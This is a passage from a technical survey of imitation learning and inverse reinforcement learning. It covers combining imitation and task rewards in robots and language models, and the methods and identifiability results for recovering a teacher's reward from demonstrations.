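Here the designers knew the task but couldn't write down what it means to move naturally. A character rewarded only for going forward tends to learn an asymmetric gait with flailing arms. Designers had tried penalizing effort and hard impacts, but Peng and colleagues judge that these penalties took a lot of insight to design and often yielded only modest improvements. Adversarial imitation, which learns the imitation reward from data, had not yet matched standard animation methods either. A clip of a person moving takes the place of the part of the reward that designers couldn't write.

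The clip contains only poses, so the character still has to find the forces that produce them, and it can depart from the clip to recover from a push. Removing either the imitation reward or the task reward made the results worse. Training also used the clip for starting poses. Many runs began in the middle of the clip, so a character learning a flip could practise the landing before it had mastered the take-off. Peng and colleagues found this critical for the most dynamic skills.

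In robot hands the copying term served mainly to speed up the search, as it had for the ball and cup. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) introduced the demonstration-augmented policy gradient for a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The learner starts with behavioural cloning and then follows the combined gradient

$$g=\sum_{(s,a)\in\rho_\pi}\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a)+\sum_{(s,a)\in\rho_D}\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,w(s,a).$$

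The left-hand sum runs over the learner's own attempts. $A^\pi$ measures how much better an action turned out than the learner's average, so this sum makes successful actions more likely. The right-hand sum runs over the demonstrations and makes the teacher's actions more likely, which is ordinary cloning weighted by $w$. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) explains that $w$ shrinks to zero during training, so that by the end only task success counts.

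The method needed up to 30 times less practice than reinforcement learning from scratch, even though the learner from scratch had hand-shaped rewards. It also produced more human-like and more robust movement. According to *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the learners surpassed the demonstrations but kept their style, which is a little odd for a method whose copying term disappears. A likely explanation is that, as with the ball and cup, the search starts near the teacher's behavior and stops at the first good solution it finds. Letting the weight go to zero therefore frees the learner to drop the teacher's habits where they get in the way of the task, but doesn't remove the rest.

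### Humanoid robots

Humanoid training still adds together rewards for task success and imitation. *HDMI* (2025) trains humanoids from videos of people handling objects. Four rewards for following the person's body have weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1. Moving the object as the person did has a weight of 2, and making the right contact with it has a weight of 5. We can't tell from the weights alone which term matters most, since the terms may have different ranges. One robot trained this way opened a door and walked through it 67 times in a row, adapting its steps to where it started.

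The "task" in such a sum also comes from the demonstration. Designers treat the object's path and the contacts in the recording as the goal, and the movement of the limbs as the manner. *ResMimic* (2025) shows why this separation is useful. Its recordings had errors, with hands passing through the surface of a box. A robot that concentrated on tracking these motions knocked the box over, earned little reward, and soon learned to back away from it. A virtual force that held the box near its intended path early in training fixed this. A separate experiment removed the reward for contact. The robot then settled on a way of handling the object that could work in the training simulator but failed in a second simulator and on the real robot. With the contact reward, it used its torso and arms together, as the person had, and this worked in the second simulator and on the real robot too. The person's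 choice of what to touch the object with therefore had a benefit that wasn't apparent in the training simulator.

Copying a demonstration too strictly can reduce task success as much as copying it too little. *HuMI* (2026) trains humanoids from demonstrations recorded without a robot, using a reward that normally varies how tightly the hands must follow their targets. In one experiment, the reward instead required tight tracking throughout a task in which the robot squats to pick something up. Success fell from 17 of 20 attempts to 5 of 10, because the robot fell over or got stuck in a barely stable pose. The samples are small, and a gap this large would turn up about 8% of the time even if the two rewards were equally good. Still, it is plausible that the strict tracking caused the failures. A person's hand can follow a given path through a deep squat because the person's legs and trunk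 keep the balance, but a robot with different proportions may need to let its hand drift to stay upright.

*Workhorse* (2026) uses a copying term for a different purpose, to choose among postures that satisfy the task. Its controller receives target positions for five parts of the robot's body. Many postures can meet these targets, and the task reward scores only the torso and wrists, so it doesn't determine the position of the rest of the body. A "style" reward does this by scoring all 14 parts against a complete pose computed from the five targets. The style target is therefore partly calculated rather than observed in a person's movements. The task terms ensure that the wrists still reach their targets. All of these terms have a weight of one.

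### Language models

Developers of language models arrived at the same kind of sum. They first train a model to imitate text, including demonstrations of good answers, and then improve it by reinforcement learning on a score for each response. The score may come from a program that checks the answer or from a second model that predicts human ratings. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the imitation-trained model gives response $y$ to some prompt, and $r(y)$ the score. A common objective for the new model $\pi$ is

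$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The sum after $\beta$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new one moves away. To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Put this into $J$, and $\pi_0$ cancels:

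$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

Only the last sum depends on $\pi$. It is the divergence from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best model is $\pi\propto\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$, which weights each response's probability under imitation by a factor that grows with its score.

Suppose the imitation-trained model $\pi_0$ gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and B scores one point more. With $\beta=1$, the new model gives B 23% of the time. With $\beta=0.25$ that rises to 86%, and with $\beta=0.1$ to more than 99.9%. An answer that has zero probability under $\pi_0$ stays at zero whatever its score.

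Splitting the logarithm shows how this relates to inferring a reward. The penalty equals $\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_0(y)$ plus $\beta$ times the entropy of $\pi$, so the new model behaves like an entropy-regularised agent whose reward is

$$r(y)+\beta\log\pi_0(y).$$

The second term is the simplest reward that explains the imitated behaviour, the one that Cao and colleagues' formula gives for $v=0$. Training with this penalty therefore adds a reward inferred from demonstrations to the task reward.

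The same formula applies to the curved reach. Let $\pi_0$ be a bell curve over bows, centred on 10 cm with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the task reward be $-ah^2$. The most probable bow under $\pi^*$ is again $10b/(a+b)$, now with $b=\beta/(2\sigma^2)$. The weight $b$ is therefore the inverse variance that Calinon and colleagues measured, multiplied by $\beta/2$, and $\beta$ cannot be obtained from the demonstrations.

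In language models, the choice of $\beta$ mostly reflects how far the developers trust the score. A model that predicts human ratings is reliable on responses like those it was trained on, but optimisation tends to find strange responses that the rating model overrates. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) used a penalty of this kind for OpenAI's InstructGPT, with $\beta=0.02$. Reinforcement learning had made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension, and two remedies were tried in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Raising $\beta$ as far as 2, a hundred times the usual value, did not repair the damage, and large values sharply reduced the score the model was meant to improve. Adding an imitation loss on the original training text did repair it on two reading tests, once the loss's coefficient reached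 about 20. Both changes pull the model back towards imitation, but the penalty acts on the responses the model gives during reinforcement learning, while the added loss acts on a broad sample of text that those responses may never resemble.

Methods from 2025 bring the demonstrations themselves into reinforcement learning, much as the combined gradient did for robot hands. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, minimise

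$$(1-\mu)\,L_{\text{RL}}+\mu\,L_{\text{demo}},$$

where $L_{\text{demo}}$ is the ordinary cloning loss on a stronger model's solutions and $\mu$ falls as training goes on. They also weight each token of a demonstration, a token being a word or part of a word. If the learner gives the teacher's token probability $p$, its weight is $p(1-p)$. The weight is largest at $p=0.5$ and close to zero for tokens that the learner already predicts or finds very improbable. The aim is to learn from the teacher without wrecking the learner's own way of reasoning.

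*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan et al., 2025) addresses the opposite mistake of learning too little from steps the learner finds unlikely. The method mixes a stronger model's solutions with the learner's own attempts and scores them all the same way. Standard corrections for using another model's data would nearly ignore any step to which the learner gives a low probability. The method instead strengthens the signal from those steps, because they may be what the learner lacks.

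Both groups have to decide what to do when the teacher takes a step the learner would rarely take. The step may be a useful technique or just the teacher's phrasing. The score for the final answer helps tell which only if the learner tries the problem with and without the step.

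## How do methods choose one objective among those that fit?

Tuning a mixed criterion by hand gives the robot an objective but doesn't establish what the teacher wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning adds an assumption to pick one of the many rewards that fit the demonstrations. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) observe in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have not agreed on how to pick a reward, and often base the choice on the task or a rule of thumb.

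Two worlds from earlier sections help compare the assumptions. In one, an optimal teacher always walks to room 3 of three rooms, then somebody locks room 3. In the other, an entropy-regularised teacher switches out of state 1 and stays in state 2 nine times in ten, then the switch stops working.

### The widest margin

Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the teacher's action beats the next-best action by as much as possible. In the notation of their feasibility condition, they solve

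$$\max_R\;\sum_s\min_{a\neq a_1}\big[(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\big](s)\;-\;\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|,$$

where $R$ must satisfy that condition and no $|R(s)|$ may exceed a limit $R_{\max}$. The bracket measures how much better the teacher's action is than action $a$ in state $s$. Without the limit, doubling $R$ would double the margin for ever. The penalty $\lambda$ favours rewards that are zero in most states. Everything here is linear or can be made so, and a computer solves such problems quickly.

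With three rooms, the margin in every room is $R_3-\max(R_1,R_2)$. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and $\lambda$ is below 1.5, the best choice is $(-1,-1,1)$. Between 1.5 and 3 it is $(0,0,1)$, and above 3 it is zero everywhere, so a heavy penalty brings back the degenerate solution. Rooms 1 and 2 always get equal rewards, because lowering only one doesn't widen the margin. Once room 3 is locked, the learner therefore predicts that the teacher won't care which of the other two it gets, though nothing in the demonstrations supports this.

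Nathan Ratliff and colleagues refined the idea in 2006. As Rawat and Rust describe it, they made the required margin grow with the difference between the teacher's policy and the alternative. For a reward with weights $w$ on known features, the requirement is roughly

$$w\cdot\mu_E\;\ge\;w\cdot\mu(\pi)+L(\pi)\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi,$$

where $\mu$ stands for discounted feature totals, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, and $L(\pi)$ measures how far $\pi$ departs from the teacher. A near-copy of the teacher may score almost as well, while a wildly different policy must score much worse.

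Both versions assume that the demonstration clearly beats every alternative. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that real demonstrations are noisy and that the features always miss something the teacher cared about. If a driver takes the motorway on six days out of ten and the back roads on the other four, no reward can make each route beat the other by a margin.

### A prior over rewards

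Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir (2007) proposed keeping all the candidates and giving each a probability. The learner starts with a prior $p(R)$ and updates it on the recorded choices $D$ by Bayes' rule:

$$p(R\mid D)\;\propto\;p(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\pi_R(a\mid s).$$

They took $\pi_R$ to be the policy of a Boltzmann-rational teacher and sampled $R$ from the resulting posterior. They also showed that Ng and Russell's margin method corresponds to choosing the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero and so favors rewards that are zero in most states.

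More data removes the influence of the prior only where the data can tell rewards apart. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, a reward for an entropy-regularised teacher amounts to a policy $\pi$ plus a free value $v(s)$ for each state. The likelihood depends on $\pi$ alone, so

$$p(v\mid D)=\int p(v\mid\pi)\,p(\pi\mid D)\,d\pi.$$

As recordings accumulate, $p(\pi\mid D)$ narrows to the teacher's true policy and $p(v\mid D)$ approaches $p(v\mid\pi)$. This limit is the prior's conditional distribution over $v$ given the policy, and more recordings in the same environment will not change it.

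In the world with the switch, suppose a learner gives each of the four rewards an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Before any data arrive, the log-odds that the teacher chooses the disabled switch in state 1 have a standard deviation of $1.41\sigma$. Unlimited recordings reduce it only to $0.67\sigma$, with a central estimate that corresponds to a probability of 77%. If the learner instead expects switching out of state 1 to be unpleasant and gives that reward a prior mean of −5, the same recordings give a probability of 24%.

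The remaining spread at least lets the user see that the objective is uncertain, which a single reward can't do. The main practical drawback of Bayesian methods is the computation they need. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) reports that they had worked only in fairly simple environments, such as small worlds with discrete states.

### Maximum entropy

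Ziebart and colleagues started in 2008 from feature matching. Let $\phi(\tau)$ add up the features along a path $\tau$, say kilometres of motorway and number of left turns, and let $\mu_E$ be the teacher's averages. Many probability distributions over paths have these averages. The principle of maximum entropy picks the one that is otherwise as random as possible:

$$\max_p\;-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\tau p(\tau)\phi(\tau)=\mu_E,\quad\sum_\tau p(\tau)=1.$$

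Attach a multiplier $\theta$ to the feature constraint and $\eta$ to the other one. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log p(\tau)-1+\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)+\eta=0$, and hence

$$p(\tau)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau')}.$$

The multipliers are now the reward weights $\theta$, and paths with more reward are exponentially more likely. The learner finds $\theta$ by maximising the likelihood of the recorded paths. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is $\mu_E-\mathbb{E}_\theta[\phi]$, so each step raises the weight of any feature whose average is higher in the teacher's paths than in the model's.

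Gleave and Toyer mention a game-theoretic justification for choosing the maximum-entropy distribution. It gives the smallest expected log loss if an opponent may choose the true distribution from all those that match the averages.

The principle also gives a reason for the robot builders' inverse-variance weights. In *Optimal Control and Inverse Optimal Control by Distribution Matching*, Arenz, Abdulsamad and Neumann match the variance of a movement as well as its mean. For a single choice, such as a reach's bow $h$, with mean 10 cm and standard deviation $\sigma$, the maximum-entropy distribution is a bell curve, and its reward is $-(h-10)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. Over a whole movement, the weights no longer equal the inverse variances, because the arm's dynamics also affect how much the movement varies at each point in time.

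Maximum entropy also assumes that people take equally good routes equally often. Suppose a fork leads left to one road and right to ten, all equally good. A maximum-entropy driver takes each of the eleven roads equally often, and so goes left about 9% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational driver compares only the best continuation on each side, and so goes left half the time. Rawat and Rust treat the Boltzmann driver's behaviour as a bias that maximum entropy removes. But if the ten roads are nearly identical lanes, they seem unlikely to attract ten times as many drivers as the single road.

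Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Rawat and Rust report that it was nearly 80% accurate on journeys held back from the fitting. This is good evidence that the model predicts routes in Pittsburgh, but much weaker evidence about what the drivers preferred.

Maximum entropy gives a unique distribution over paths but not always a unique reward, so it "resolves the ill-posedness" of the problem, as Arenz and colleagues write, only for the distribution. The second derivative of the average log-likelihood is minus the covariance of the features across paths. The likelihood is therefore flat in any direction $u$ for which $u\cdot\phi(\tau)$ is the same on every path between the same two places. For example, suppose two of the features are metres climbed and metres descended. Their difference is the height of the destination minus the height of the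 start, whatever the route. A driver who dislikes every metre up and equally enjoys every metre down therefore chooses the same routes as a driver who ignores hills. The two drivers behave differently only when they can choose their destinations, because the one who dislikes climbing will then avoid trips to the hilltop.

The path formula needs care when actions have uncertain results. It is tempting to multiply in the transition probabilities and use

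$$p(\tau)\;\propto\;\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,e^{f(s_t,a_t)},$$

where $f$ is the reward. Gleave and Toyer show what goes wrong with an agent that can reach a goal by a safe road or by a shortcut that ends in disaster half the time. Let the goal earn 1 and the disaster −100, once and without discounting. The safe path gets weight $e^1$, the lucky shortcut $\tfrac12e^1$, and the unlucky one almost nothing. The formula therefore has the agent taking the shortcut on a third of its journeys and practically always being lucky, which no policy can achieve. An entropy-regularised agent with these rewards would almost never take the shortcut, since its average reward is −49.5.

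Ziebart and colleagues fixed this in 2010 by maximising causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's actions, not the randomness of the world. Maximising it gives the entropy-regularised teacher with its softened Bellman equation.

Cao and colleagues criticize the simple path formula for assuming a short-sighted teacher, because they take it to mean that the teacher chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{f(s,a)}$. This criticism is fair when the environment involves chance, but too harsh when it is deterministic. Gleave and Toyer prove that in a deterministic environment the formula agrees exactly with a teacher who plans ahead. The formula divides by a total over whole paths, so later rewards influence the first step.

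Every update of $\theta$ requires the model's expected features, and computing them takes a new round of planning. Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, avoids most of this work. It samples paths from a policy $q$ that it improves only a little after each update, and corrects for the mismatch between $q$ and the model by weighting each path by $e^{R(\tau)}/q(\tau)$, where $R(\tau)$ is the path's total reward. This made neural-network rewards practical for simulated robots, but it doesn't reduce the number of rewards that fit the demonstrations.

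### Setting one action's reward to zero

Kang proves that the economists' usual normalisation, which declares the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, is enough to identify the reward of an entropy-regularised teacher. Let the anchor action $b_s$ earn 0 and let $\lambda=1$. Cao and colleagues' formula for the reward of that action then becomes

$$v(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')\mid s,b_s]-\log\pi(b_s\mid s).$$

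This has the form of a Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action, so it has exactly one solution. Putting $v$ back into the formula gives every other reward. The choice of anchor makes a great difference in the world with the switch:

| Assumption | Switch out of 1 | Stay in 1 | Switch out of 2 | Stay in 2 | Teacher picks disabled switch in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
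| Staying earns 0 | 21.97 | 0 | −21.97 | 0 | over 99.9% |
| Switching earns 0 | 0 | −1.16 | 0 | 1.16 | 76% |

Both rows reproduce the recorded behaviour exactly. Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". These descriptions are compatible because an anchor never stops the model from fitting a policy, but a wrong anchor can lead to inaccurate predictions about a changed environment.

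Some changes to the environment don't require an anchor, though. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that no anchor is needed to compare two policies in the teacher's own environment, because shaping doesn't affect the comparison. Shaping also cancels when an action is banned, as long as the remaining actions lead where they did before, so every reward in the feasible set gives the same forecast. The same is true of a fine or subsidy if the learner knows how much the money matters to the teacher. The anchor matters when an available action leads somewhere new, as with the broken switch.

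The best anchors are supported by outside evidence, which a zero chosen for convenience lacks. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and Kang notes that the cost of a new engine is specified in the model rather than inferred from behaviour.

### Rewards that depend on the state alone

Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) tried to have the learner separate the reward from the shaping by itself. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a policy against a discriminator, as Ho and Ermon's does, but gives the discriminator a particular form:

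$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Here $D$ estimates the probability that a step came from the teacher, $\pi$ is the learner's policy, and $g$ and $h$ are neural networks. When training succeeds completely, $\pi$ equals the teacher's policy and $D$ is one half everywhere, so $f$ must equal $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the reward that only restates the teacher's behaviour. The network $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping and leave the true reward in $g$.

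If $g$ could depend on the action, this would fail, because any change in $h$ could be offset by a change in $g$. It can work if $g$ depends only on the state and the world is deterministic and decomposable. Two states are linked if some state leads to both of them, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The world is decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Gleave and Toyer prove that $g$ then equals the true reward plus a constant, provided that the true reward depends only on the state and training reaches its global optimum.

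Their example of a failure is a grid coloured like a chessboard on which every move goes to a neighbouring square. White squares lead only to black squares and black squares only to white, so no white square is linked to a black one. With $\gamma=0.9$, adding 10 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 9 from every black one raises the total discounted reward of any route that starts on white by exactly 10, because every route must alternate colours. The teacher's choices therefore can't show whether it likes white squares. If the teacher could also stand still, its choices would show this, and the grid would be decomposable.

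The requirement is stricter when actions have random outcomes. Under the general rule from Kang, a constant potential must then be the only kind with the same average next value under every action. Suppose that from any of three rooms, one action leads to room 2 and the other leads to room 1 or room 3 with equal probability. A potential of 0, 5 and 10 for the three rooms averages 5 under both actions. It changes the rooms' rewards by −4.5, 0.5 and 5.5 but doesn't affect behaviour, so the learner can't tell whether the teacher prefers room 3 to room 1.

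Fu and colleagues tested transfer with a simulated four-legged "ant". After learning from demonstrations by an intact ant, the learner had to move one with two disabled legs. According to Rawat and Rust, the learner trained with Ho and Ermon's method failed completely, while the reward from Fu and colleagues' method let the ant develop a crawling gait. The reward was therefore useful for one large change of body, but it is less clear whether the theorem explains this success, because Gleave and Toyer couldn't determine whether standard simulated-robot tasks or Atari games are decomposable.

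A nearly uninformative reward can also produce good performance. Gleave and Toyer cite a result showing that a fixed positive reward for every step is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends when it falls. Some software forces the learned reward to be positive until a run ends, so it may "solve" such a task regardless of what it has learned from the teacher. Gleave and Toyer recommend testing on tasks of fixed length instead.

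In many applications, the action itself matters to the teacher. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read serialized fiction and may have to pay for the next episode. Lee and colleagues combined adversarial training with an anchor, the assumption that a reader who quits gets nothing from then on. This let them separate enjoyment of an episode from the wish to see what comes next, and then simulate other prices. They found that making the weaker episodes free and charging for the most engaging ones keeps people reading and raises revenue. The anchor is reasonable if quitting is final. If readers return months later, quitting has some value, and the split between present and future enjoyment changes.

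### Few changes and few features

A teacher's objective may change during a task, but allowing a separate reward at every time step makes the ambiguity worse. Shehab and colleagues choose the sequence of rewards that fits the policy and changes the fewest times. Their algorithm starts at the end of the task and uses binary search to find the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain. It then continues backwards from the start of that stretch. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time.

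Finding a long stretch is informative because a constant reward can't explain every behaviour. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, two steps impose $2mn$ equations on $mn$ rewards and $2n$ state values. With three or more actions, there are more equations than unknowns, so in general no constant reward fits. Several rewards may still fit the same stretch, and the algorithm takes any one of them.

The method assumes that preferences change rarely and abruptly. If a teacher gradually gets hungry, an exact fit may need a change at nearly every step, which would show that the assumption is wrong. But real policies are estimated from limited data, so the practical version of the method allows for estimation error. If it allows for enough error, it could fit a gradual change as two or three sudden ones.

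Shehab and colleagues also consider a teacher whose weights on a few fixed concerns change over time. They write the reward at time $t$ as $r_t=U\alpha_t$, where the columns of $U$ are unknown features and $\alpha_t$ holds their current weights. Using as few features as possible means minimising the rank of the matrix whose columns are the $r_t$. That problem is hard in general, so they replace rank with a convex substitute that can be minimised efficiently. The recovered features need not match the teacher's own concerns, because any invertible mixture of the columns of $U$, with the weights adjusted, gives the same rewards.

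### Guarding against the worst case

A learner may not need to guess the reward if it can find an action that is tolerable under all the candidates. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define a loss $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ for choosing $x$ when the true reward is $r$, and propose

$$x^*\in\arg\min_x\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathcal{L}(r,x),$$

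where $\mathcal{F}$ is the feasible set. The choice $x$ may be a policy, a prediction or a reward. They call the worst-case loss that remains the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. If it is too large, the learner needs more evidence or must accept a weaker guarantee. They point out that many imitation methods already follow this rule, and Abbeel and Ng's is a clear case, since it keeps the loss small under every allowed set of weights.

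Suppose room 3 is locked and the learner has to send the teacher to one of the other rooms, whose rewards lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If it always picks room 1, it can lose up to 1 point. If it tosses a coin, the worst expected loss is 0.5 points, and no other rule does better. So the uninformativeness of the recordings is 0.5 for this task, but 0 for imitating the teacher while room 3 is open.

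When the learner has to output a reward, the answer with the smallest worst-case error may lie outside the feasible set. If the rewards are rescaled so that room 3 earns 1 and the worst room earns 0, the candidates for $(R_1,R_2)$ form an L, with one of the two rewards equal to 0 and the other anywhere from 0 to 1. The point $(0.5,0.5)$ has the smallest maximum distance to these candidates. It can't be the true reward, because neither room earns 0, but it is never further than 0.71 from the true reward, while every point on the L could be off by at least 1.

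Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probabilities over the candidates, so their rule doesn't use such probabilities even when they exist. If nine teachers in ten prefer room 2, a Bayesian learner goes to room 2, while the worst-case learner still tosses its coin. The rule also depends on how large the rewards may be, which Lazzati and Metelli restrict to the range from 0 to 1. Without some such limit, the shaping in the switch world could make the worst-case loss arbitrarily large.

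### Rewards from expert text

When a language model writes, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each new token leads to exactly one next state. Suppose an expert writer is entropy-regularised with weight $\lambda$ and doesn't discount. Adding up Cao and colleagues' formula along an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the state values cancel in pairs and leave

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\pi_E(y\mid x)+v(x),$$

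where $\pi_E(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the expert gives that answer. If $\lambda$ is known, expert text therefore shows how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt. It doesn't show whether the expert thinks more highly of an answer to one prompt than of an answer to a different one.

It also leaves open how the total reward is divided among the tokens. In a proof, all the reward could belong to the last line or to the step that contains the idea. A method that recovers a reward for each step of an argument must get this division from its own assumptions. Making the reward depend only on the state doesn't help, because each stretch of text has only one predecessor, and continuations of different texts are never linked. The choice of division doesn't harm a model that only continues the text, since appending a token always has the same effect, but it could mislead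 someone who uses the step rewards to find where an argument went wrong.

Training a model on a recovered reward and measuring how well it writes is a weak test of whether the reward is right, because even $\lambda\log\pi_E$, which only reflects how likely the expert is to write each answer, would pass. A more demanding test would compare the reward's ranking with the expert's own on answers the expert would hardly ever write, such as a sound argument in clumsy prose and a polished one with a false step.

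## How far do demonstrations in several environments settle the matter?

A learner that does not rely on any of these assumptions can observe the same teacher in another environment. In a single environment, a teacher may choose an action because it likes the action itself or because it likes where the action leads. If the action leads somewhere different in the new environment and the teacher still chooses it, the teacher probably likes the action itself. If the teacher stops choosing it, the teacher liked where the action originally led.

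### Breaking the switch on purpose

In the two-state world, the teacher switches out of state 1 and stays in state 2 nine times in ten, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$. This behaviour is consistent with any gap in value between the states, $x=v(2)-v(1)$. The learner then disables the switch and observes the teacher again. In state 1, the log-odds of choosing the disabled switch over staying equal the difference in immediate reward, $f(1,\text{switch})-f(1,\text{stay})=\ln 9-0.9x$.

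Suppose the teacher now chooses evenly between the two actions. Then the difference is zero, and

$$x=\frac{\ln 9}{0.9}\approx 2.44.$$

Substituting this back gives a reward of −2.303 for either action in state 1 and 0.139 for either action in state 2, up to a constant. The teacher prefers state 2 and doesn't care about switching itself. An earlier learner reached the same numbers only because it was given the assumption that the reward depends on the state alone, which here can be inferred from the teacher's behaviour.

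State 2 provides a check because $f(2,\text{stay})-f(2,\text{switch})$ also equals $\ln 9-0.9x$, so a teacher who chooses evenly in state 1 must also choose evenly in state 2. If the teacher doesn't, no single reward fits both sets of recordings, and either the teacher's reward has changed or the learner has the wrong behavioural model.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result. An entropy-regularised teacher faces the same reward in two environments, with discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ and dynamics $P$ and $\tilde P$. They call the pair *value-distinguishing* if the equation

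$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a$$

holds only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. The left-hand side is a change to the reward that leaves no trace in the first environment, and the right-hand side is one that leaves no trace in the second. The condition therefore says that only a constant can escape both. Their Theorem 2 states that under this condition the reward that fits both policies either doesn't exist or is unique up to a constant. A second environment thus does the job of the normalisation that Hao and colleagues had to add when they carried a reward over from one environment alone.

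The theorem assumes that an action in a given state earns the same reward in both environments. This assumption fails if the teacher dislikes arriving in state 2, because state 2 can't be reached from state 1 once the switch is broken. In that case, seeing the teacher choose evenly between the two dead actions doesn't narrow down $x$.

Changing only the discount factor can also be enough. With $\tilde\gamma=0.8$, the log-odds of switching out of state 1 would be $2.197-0.1x$, so a teacher who simply prefers state 2 would switch 87.6% of the time instead of 90%. But it is hard to find two teachers who want the same thing and differ in patience by a known amount.

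A single environment can replace two if the task ends. Kim and colleagues studied this case in 2021 for an entropy-regularised teacher in a deterministic world, where the reward stays the same over time and there is none after the end. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to worlds with chance and to any known final reward. On the last step the teacher has no future to consider, so its choices reflect only the immediate rewards, as they do with the broken switch. On the step before, they also reflect how much better it is to end up in one state than in the other. The teacher who simply prefers state 2 would choose evenly on the last step and switch out of state 1 with probability 0.9 on every earlier one. To use this difference, the learner needs many short recordings instead of one long one. The learner would still fail on the grid coloured like a chessboard, because all routes from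 the same square visit white squares at the same times.

### Counting what stays hidden

It is hard to check by eye whether two environments are value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a calculation. Let $P^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the learner can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

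$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

The left columns span the reward changes that the first environment hides, and the right columns span those that the second hides. Each environment hides $n$ independent changes, always including the constant, so the matrix has rank at most $2n-1$. If the rank is $2n-1$, both environments hide only the constant in common. For the working and the broken switch, $n$ is 2 and the rank is 3, as required. Rolland and colleagues also generated 100 random examples with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was always 35, the maximum. A similar condition covers three or more teachers.

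Real environments are less informative than random ones because they tend to share structure. Rolland and colleagues prove that if neither the teacher nor the rest of the state affects how some part of the state evolves, then no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. For example, a farmer may love sunshine for its own sake but cannot affect how much there is, so this love never shows in the farmer's choices.

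Rolland and colleagues ask when all the rewards that fit demonstrations from two environments lead to optimal behaviour in a third. They do exactly when demonstrations from the third would give the learner no new information about the reward. In a windy grid with 400 states, where the wind changes independently of the agent's actions, the learner never identified the reward. But after it had learned from four teachers who faced different wind patterns, a fifth added no information, and an agent trained on the reward it inferred behaved optimally in a wind pattern that none of the teachers had faced.

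They found the same in an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random. The rank was 552, below the 799 needed for identification, but the recovered reward still correctly predicted investment in a third environment with much larger fluctuations. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, the learner recovered the three weights exactly.

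### Two environments that hardly differ

A rank test gives the same result for a switch that never works and for one that fails once in a hundred tries, but the two are very different for a learner with limited data. The table compares two teachers who behave identically when the switch works perfectly. One prefers state 2, while the other has the reward built from $v=(0,0)$ and so likes its usual actions for their own sake.

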